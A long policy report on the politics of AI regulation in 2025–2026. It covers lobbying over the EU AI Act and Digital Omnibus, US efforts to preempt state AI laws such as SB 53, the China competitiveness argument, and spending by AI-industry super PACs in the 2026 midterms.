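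The American government also opposed the code. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported in April 2025 that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object. The final version appeared in July 2025 with 40 measures. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta, which had called the second draft "regulatory overreach," refused. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it may do so in other ways. The changes to the third draft kept risks such as nuclear weapons and loss of human oversight on the mandatory list, so they weakened the treatment of discrimination more than that of the risks safety advocates cared about most.

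### The Digital Omnibus

In the same month, the Commission turned down requests from several European industries to pause the Act. Four months later, it proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several technology laws. Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said that companies needed technical standards and guidance before the rules took effect, and that these were not ready (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*).

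Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares the proposal with industry papers. The table also includes what legislators finally adopted in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| What companies or trade groups asked for | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
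| Delay high-risk rules until a year after standards are ready | Delay of almost a year and a half | Delay to fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| Stop registering systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Accepted | Rejected, but with a simpler form |
| Allow wider use of sensitive personal data to detect bias | Accepted | Accepted where strictly necessary |
| Pause the entire Act (Meta) | Not accepted | Not accepted |

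The law firm Slaughter and May wrote that the proposed delay followed intense lobbying and perceived pressure from the Trump administration. Technology companies' yearly spending on EU lobbying had risen from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, although that covers all digital laws. The delay is weak evidence of influence, because the standards were late and enforcing rules that nobody knows how to satisfy makes little sense. The attempt to end public registration of companies that declare themselves exempt is stronger evidence, because the missing standards don't explain it and two trade groups had asked for it.

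Parliament and the governments then restored registration. They also kept a weakened duty to train staff, which the Commission had wanted to drop, and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Parliament had approved its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, so the delay had broad support across parties. The law took effect on July 27, six days before the original deadline for most high-risk systems.

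Much of the Act now applies, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out.

| Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission power to fine general-purpose providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | August 2, 2026 |
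| Machine-readable marks on output of generators already on sale in August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as toys and medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The postponement gives companies another 16 months to launch hiring or credit software that may never have to comply with the high-risk rules, because systems already on the market when those rules begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. The duties on frontier developers took effect on schedule, but advocates lost a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped consumers claim compensation for harm from AI. The Commission abandoned it in 2025 as part of its drive to cut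 regulation.

### Does the Act hold Europe back?

In every round of lobbying, opponents said that the Act would leave Europe behind the United States and China. The 150 companies predicted "disproportionate compliance costs" and a productivity gap across the Atlantic. O wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect ban European ones. Mensch's verdict on the Act suggests that O was wrong, at least about the version that passed.

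According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the Commission estimates that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. A bank with ten such systems would hardly notice the resulting €240,000 to €400,000 or so, but a five-person company with one product might have to delay hiring someone. The Commission had an interest in a low figure because it wrote the original proposal. Legislators have since conceded in the Omnibus that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, so the true cost is probably higher for now. The estimate also excludes general-purpose models, which were Mistral and Aleph Alpha's concern.

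Even a much higher figure could not explain why Europe fell behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost two years before the Act entered into force, and the high-risk rules still don't apply. Investors may have held back because they expected strict rules, and older laws, especially on data protection, may have discouraged some projects. But other causes seem larger. The AI Now Institute's *Situating the Current Political Moment* points to Europe's lack of home-grown digital platforms. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the observatory that generative AI grew out of data and computing power that a few American companies already controlled. American companies also had more funding. Mistral's first €105 million was a large sum for a company four weeks old, but Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

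The Act binds American companies that sell in Europe as well as their European rivals. But the American companies can spread the fixed costs of compliance over far more customers, or keep a product out of Europe, which a start-up with only European customers cannot do. In May 2023, Sam Altman threatened to pull OpenAI out of the EU if it could not comply, but he retracted the threat within days.

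Some critics want deeper changes than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed the problem without solving it. If so, Europe could simplify the rules for hiring tools and medical devices without changing the systemic-risk duties, which apply to the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. The competitiveness argument is weakest against those duties, yet lobbyists have often used it against the whole Act.

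## The attempt to override American state AI laws

The claim that safety rules help foreign rivals became official American policy in January 2025. Within days of returning to office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. Trump called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, as the law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry."

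After Biden's order was revoked, the states were the most likely source of binding American rules on frontier models. In March 2025 Google asked the administration to preempt state laws on such models, and OpenAI complained that a patchwork of state laws was "bogging down innovation." That month the states had more than 781 AI bills pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025).

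### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI, without putting federal rules in their place. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a Senate Commerce Committee paper opposing the ban, warned that such a ban would block even lawsuits over fraud or wrongful death in which an AI system had played a part. The loose wording allowed that reading, but a later version exempted "generally applicable" laws, which would probably have protected an ordinary fraud case. The exemption would not have protected a law written specifically for frontier developers.

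Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium. After the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants. The bill added $500 million to the grant program, but the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that a state with AI laws could lose its share of the full $42.5 billion. Supporters also renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and cut it to five years, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

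These concessions did not save the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted protection for children and recording artists, abandoned a compromise with Cruz and forced a vote on removing it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, but the moratorium clearly lacked the votes it needed.

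Trump, Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce still wanted a moratorium that autumn, either in the annual defense bill or by executive order, according to S&P Global (2025). Congress left it out of the defense bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders or force ideological bias into models.

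A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" laws, and states with laws on the list would lose broadband money left over after paying for networks. Other agencies were to consider withholding grants unless states agreed not to enforce such laws.

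The order's provisions closest to California's SB 53 concerned disclosure. The order asked the Commerce Department to identify laws that might violate the First Amendment by compelling developers to report information. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state ones.

Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, opposed the FCC's effort, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

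The administration may have achieved more with a letter to a Utah legislator. Republican state representative Doug Fiefia had proposed a bill much like SB 53, and it cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia's voters did not seem to object to the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to introduce the bill again.

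### The dispute over Colorado's law

Colorado was the only state the order named. Its 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination when making or using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The order claimed that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. The law had little to do with catastrophic risk, but a ruling against it could have given the administration a precedent for challenging other state AI laws.

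Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law. No court had ruled when Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new law relies on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that it dropped important testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not its only cause, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

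Seven weeks later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that used Colorado's law as its example. Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* points out that the state had already repealed that law. Federal law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the FTC reasons that a company does so if it secretly adjusts a model's answers to serve an ideology. The FTC concludes that a state law requiring such adjustments would conflict with federal law and be "impliedly preempted."

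Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the proposal's target as *undisclosed* objectives, which leaves a gap in this reasoning. A company that told users how it had adjusted a model to comply with state law would have a good case that it had deceived nobody, and could then obey both laws. EPIC (2026) denied that the FTC has any authority to preempt state law. The proposal was still pending in late November. Even if courts accepted the theory, it would hardly affect SB 53, which does not dictate a model's answers.

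### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The recommendations in its framework were nonbinding, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The White House combined preemption with protections for children and warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. Blackburn had released her own draft two days earlier. Alston & Bird found that it generally shared the framework's priorities but differed on copyright, developers' liability and repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Her objection in 2025 was apparently to removing state protections without replacing them, since she was willing to work on a national law. Congress has passed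 neither proposal.

In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan proposed a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate its use. In return, the largest frontier developers would have faced federal requirements for safety plans and independent audits every six months. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia, who later called three years "a lifetime in AI," and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the freeze, warning that companies would use it to challenge all sorts of state measures in court.

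The lawmakers behind the draft then split it up and introduced its catastrophic-risk provisions on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developers, each subject to the duties of the tiers below it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
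| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending | Let a licensed outside body assess the company's safeguards continuously |

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The audits and the power to stop a release go well beyond SB 53.

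In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Despite the word "new," Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at existing laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. For safety advocates, this was a far better offer than the moratorium. Its main drawback was that states could no longer respond if the federal rules proved too weak.

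On November 19 Trahan published an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of the month, according to Lau and colleagues. Under Trahan's version, courts or officials would have to decide whether a state's law was more protective, which would be difficult if, for example, the state required faster incident reports than Congress but no audits.

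### What the 2026 election changed

Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. The current Congress ends in January, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Democrats can then keep any bill to preempt state AI laws from reaching a vote, regardless of support from the super PAC Leading the Future. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that Congress will treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed, and says broad preemption is now far less likely.

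But passing a strong safety law will still be hard. Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds majorities needed to override Trump's veto. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) notes that the election also left the litigation task force and the rest of the executive order in place. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim is more optimistic and considers strong legislation much more likely than before.

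A deadlock in Congress would help defenders of state AI laws, because those laws would remain in force. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and won attorney general's offices in Texas, Ohio and three other states. A White House letter like the one sent to Utah would probably have less influence on these officials.

### How much of a patchwork is there?

Supporters of preemption often use figures from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) counts 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131, or about 12 percent, became law. Forty states passed at least one. Texas passed 12, North Dakota and Utah 10 each, and California three, so Democratic states did not create the patchwork alone. The data stop in July, so they miss SB 53.

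A count of state AI laws does not measure how many conflict. A North Dakota law, for example, forbids stalking people with an AI-powered robot, and no developer needs a separate model for the state because of it. CCIA's analysis does not identify any two state laws that a company cannot obey at the same time.

Its president, Matt Schruers, gave more specific examples at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do so. States may also define AI products differently. These are real difficulties, and a small company may well leave a state rather than pay a lawyer to resolve them, but they concern consumer products more than frontier safety.

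Frontier safety laws are much more alike. Utah's failed bill matched the computation threshold, revenue cutoff and 15-day deadline for reporting incidents in California's SB 53. New York requires reports within 72 hours, but a developer that meets that deadline also meets California's, so the difference adds some work without creating a conflict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, proposed at the same debate that Congress match the strongest state protections and let ordinary legal principles settle any direct conflicts.

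The US Chamber of Commerce emphasizes small firms. Crenshaw, writing for the Chamber, reports that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws. This figure measures worry rather than actual costs, and few if any of these businesses train frontier models. Crenshaw also cites a California privacy rule on algorithms that officials expect to cost businesses more than half a billion dollars. Even if the rule is bad, its cost comes from one state's requirements rather than from conflicts between state laws, and an identical federal rule would extend that cost to the rest of the country.

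CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much weaker than its count of laws. The group had published a lower estimate six months earlier in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| CCIA's assumptions and results | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Extra adoption by contractors due to preemption | 20% | 20% |
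| Ten-year savings on federal contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Ten-year increase in tax revenue | up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

Neither version gives a source for the 20 percent. The tax revenue estimate is a bigger problem. For November's figure, CCIA took a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035, then counted 17.3 percent of the extra output as federal revenue. The forecast covers everything AI might add to the economy, and CCIA credits all of it to preemption, as if AI would add nothing by 2035 if states kept their laws. CCIA itself says only that adoption would "likely slow significantly" in that case.

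If preemption instead raised adoption across the economy by 20 percent, CCIA's own figure for contractors, and output rose in proportion, preemption would account for one-sixth of AI's total contribution, or about $94 billion in revenue. This result still depends on the unsupported 20 percent. CCIA calls its estimate conservative because other forecasts of AI's economic effect are higher, but using a low forecast doesn't justify attributing the whole effect to preemption.

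None of this makes 50 sets of rules desirable. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to suspend certain state laws while it prepared a national framework. But a suspension removes much of the industry's reason to want a federal law. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a rebuttal published by the New York State Senate, calls the choice between a patchwork and a coherent national law false, because the alternative on offer was almost no lasting federal law. That was true of the moratorium but not of the original FRONTIER Act, which anyone concerned only about the patchwork had good reason to support.

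### Would regulation let China win?

The argument about China, which has also appeared in paid social media posts, is more serious. Advanced AI could give the first country to have it an advantage in intelligence, cyberattacks and military planning. AI also helps to build better AI, so a small lead could grow. State laws do not restrain Chinese laboratories, and if the two countries are months apart, the United States could lose its lead through a delay of months. If a Chinese laboratory then built a dangerous system first, American precautions would not prevent the harm. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, complained that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Some people who fear AI accept part of this argument. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

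Abiri replies that giving up safety rules makes sense only if the rules slow companies enough to matter, the extra speed from dropping them produces a lasting lead, and arriving first with few safeguards makes the country safer.

Against the first, he cites a public ranking based on users' votes, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity. The evidence is old by the standards of the field, and it supports both sides. If rivals catch up within months, winning the race brings little lasting security, but a narrow lead is also easier to lose through delay.

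The second assumption is the weakest as applied to state laws. Abiri's evidence against it is not very good, because much of it comes from other industries. He notes, for example, that American regulators cut the median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9, but a ten-month wait would be very long for an AI model. The better reply is that SB 53 doesn't make companies wait for approval, and it is hard to see how publishing a plan and reporting incidents could delay them by months.

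China also regulates its own developers, contrary to what Sacks implied. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to file details of their algorithms and undergo security assessments. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. The rules mostly concern political content, including adherence to "core socialist values," and the government softened them to help its industry before they took effect, so they are poor evidence that China is guarding against catastrophe. But Chinese developers narrowed the gap while facing pre-release checks that SB 53 does not impose.

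On the third assumption, some safety rules protect a lead. For example, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they guard against theft of a model's weights, which would let a rival benefit from the training without paying for it.

Access to chips probably matters far more to the AI race with China than the paperwork required by state laws. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200. Until a new rule in November, Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. If the administration's main worry was losing to China, closing that loophole earlier would have helped more than suing Colorado.

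The China argument is stronger against pacing. The United States could well lose its lead if it halted for a long time and China did not, which is why proposals such as Barnett's depend on rival states being able to verify each other's compliance.

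## Election spending by the AI industry in 2026

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. It wants Congress to set a single light-touch standard for AI and override stricter state laws. Safety advocates responded with a rival network, Public First. Both spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterms, much of it on advertisements that never mentioned AI.

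### How Leading the Future works

The network's main committee passes most of the money it raises to two other super PACs. Think Big advertises to Democratic voters and American Mission to Republican ones. Koltai found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) that the main committee had paid out roughly $52 million by early November, including $20 million to each of them. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that a state committee, American Mission Florida, received $3 million in the first quarter of the year. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, is a dark money group that investigators have linked to undisclosed online activity.

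The super PACs must name their donors, and a handful of people supplied nearly all the money. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $100 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). NOTUS (2026) also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and Ron Conway, the Democratic donor who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it.

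The network's payees are harder to identify. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May that such payments evade disclosure rules.

The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee reported $50.3 million for that period, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The difference may have been pledges or gifts to the nonprofit, which outsiders cannot check. A large announcement is useful to a group that hopes to frighten politicians, even before the money arrives.

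That approach came from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's spokesman. The method is to build a very large fund, spend some of it punishing candidates who favor regulation the industry opposes, and give money to friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake's attacks on Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, were partly meant to show other politicians what the industry could do to them, according to a New Yorker article reposted by Coinlive. In 2025, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Trump also wanted that law, so its passage can't be attributed to Fairshake alone, but other industries had reason to copy the method.

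The advertisements follow Fairshake's example and discuss whatever local voters care about. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission, funded by the same donors, called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior." A Republican consultant in Texas told the Los Angeles Times that the network was trying to help campaigns instead of talking about its own issue all the time (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026). This is sensible campaigning, but it means that a candidate's victory doesn't give the network a mandate on AI.

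Meta kept its money separate and focused it on the states. It announced $45 million for a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million for another in California. The first aims partly to counter state efforts to regulate AI, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Innovation Council Action, a group allied with President Trump, planned to spend $100 million. The totals below exclude all three groups.

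### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a Democratic state assemblyman from Manhattan, as its first target. Bores was running for an open House seat in New York's 12th district. He was also the main author of the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted something closer to SB 53. She signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*,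 Bores calls it the strongest AI safety law in the country and says of the clash with Hochul's office, "we won," although the law that passed mostly requires disclosure.

He also writes that the network's founders wanted to "make an example" of him and promised to spend at least $10 million. Their first advertisement was about his work on AI. A later one attacked his former job at Palantir, which supplies software to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) quotes the narrator as saying, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores replied that he had quit over the ICE contract, and that people who had profited from it were now paying to attack him. Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among the network's donors. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026), current and former Palantir employees told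 Fast Company that the advertisement was highly deceptive, because the company had been much less involved in ICE's operations when Bores worked there.

Published figures for the race differ, mainly in which groups they count as supporting Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used FEC records to put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, with about $8.2 million opposing Bores and $13.2 million, from Public First's committees, supporting him. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* also counts other groups that favor tough rules and puts support for Bores at more than $18 million, but on either count more AI money supported him than opposed him.

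Bores finished a close second of five candidates in the June 23 primary, losing to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future may not have decided the race, since Lasher had been the favorite and had the support of a $10 million contribution from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The attacks may also have helped Bores. He trailed well behind the leaders when the network named him, and becoming its first target helped his campaign, as Weigel (2025) observed in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Without the attacks, much of the money that later supported him might have gone elsewhere.

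In a narrow race, $8 million of hostile advertising could still have changed the result. The network may therefore have caused Bores to lose after helping to make him a serious contender. The result alone does not show which effect was larger.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take cues from either. He also supports a moratorium on new data centers, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI and had helped write the joint poll on SB 1047, said it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

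### The money for stricter rules

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. The two groups have similar structures, except that Public First's central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, instead of a super PAC. According to the filings Koltai examined, the nonprofit gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. A third committee, Public First PAC, received $1 million and works with both parties.

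Anthropic has given the nonprofit Public First Action $40 million, about half of the $80 million the group had raised by September, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Anthropic stipulated that its corporate money could not go to elections. Public First Action could have honored this condition, since it had raised about $40 million from other donors and passed about $24 million to super PACs. But if Anthropic's money pays for salaries and issue advertising, more of the other donors' money can go to campaigns.

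Voters cannot find out who most of those other donors are, because Public First Action does not have to name them. Leading the Future's main committee is more transparent about its donors. This is awkward for the safety side, which asks AI developers to disclose more while relying heavily on undisclosed donations.

Public First is hardly more candid about AI in its advertisements. Its committees also ran pro-Trump messages for Republican voters and anti-Trump messages for Democratic voters. One quoted Trump's praise for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks.

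The network's money may have mattered most in North Carolina's 4th district. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, against the progressive challenger Nida Allam. Foushee won the March primary by about 1,200 votes, according to *A Fight Worth Having*, a partisan account from America's Undoing that puts all outside spending in the race at more than $4.4 million. Other groups also advertised for both women, but the margin was so small that the AI money could easily have decided the race. Andrabi (2026), in *AI Is the New AIPAC*, says this kind of spending is as deceptive and destructive as that of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

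Guardrails Alliance, a third group, is more openly hostile to the industry. Two Democratic operatives formed it in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future, and its backers include union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). It spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and $300,000 for his challenger.

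### Primaries, safe seats and contested races

Both networks spent most of their money before the general election. Sledge's analysis of FEC records gives these totals for direct spending on congressional candidates.

| Network | Primaries | General election, to October 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $27.4 million | $7.4 million |
| Public First | $23.3 million | $1.1 million |
| Total | $50.7 million | $8.5 million |

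The Bores race alone accounts for about 42 percent of the primary spending, most of which went to races whose outcome was in doubt. But only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending, or about $3 million, went to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on seats that its candidates already expected to hold or win.

There are two plausible reasons. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become, and a candidate in a close race has the most to lose from an unpopular donor. Primaries are also a better use of money for a group that wants influence in both parties, because fewer people vote in them, candidates are less well known, and the winner in a safe district is almost certain to reach Congress. Leading the Future gave the second reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked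 committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The group did not stop for lack of funds, since it still had $34 million at its last report before the election.

These totals omit some spending. UA.News reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Nancy Pelosi's House seat. That is more than all the general election spending the table shows for Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First said after the election it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million. These larger totals probably include state races, issue advertising and transfers.

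Spending on AI policy was a modest part of the technology money in the midterms. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won seats, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 won. The table lists some races in which the networks or Guardrails Alliance spent heavily, and it includes their spending in the primaries.

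| Candidate | Group and amount | November result |
|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, $4.1–4.8 million in support | Lost |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana House | Leading the Future, over $500,000 in support; Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina House | Leading the Future, over $500,000 in support | Lost |
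| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida House | Leading the Future, over $300,000 in support | Won |
| Scott Singer (R), Florida House | Public First, about $860,000 in support | Lost |
| Scott Wiener (D), California House | Public First, at least $3 million in support | Won |
| Jimmy Gomez (D), California House | Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against | Lost |

Graham's defeat was the network's most expensive. Accounts of the amount differ because some of the money came from Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the total at $4.8 million, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who campaigned for stronger online protections for children.

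Some of the other losses came in seats that had looked safe. In March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described Buckhout's primary victory, along with two in Texas, as all but guaranteeing new pro-OpenAI lawmakers. Flint had Trump's endorsement and was running in a Republican district. Al Olszewski, who lost the primary to Flint by 30 points, blamed the network's advertising, although advertising alone seldom explains a gap that large.

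Democrats won almost everywhere, which also hurt the Republicans whom Public First supported, so these results do not show what voters thought of AI regulation. Public First had spent about $1.6 million to help Singer win the nomination to face Moskowitz and to oppose another Republican, but Moskowitz kept the seat. Wiener and Manny Rutinel are clearer successes for advocates because both were known for regulating AI. Rutinel, who also won a House seat with Public First's support, helped write Colorado's AI law and made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign.

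In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56 percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Earlier in the year, however, AI ranked only 29th in importance among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, though it had risen faster than any other issue.

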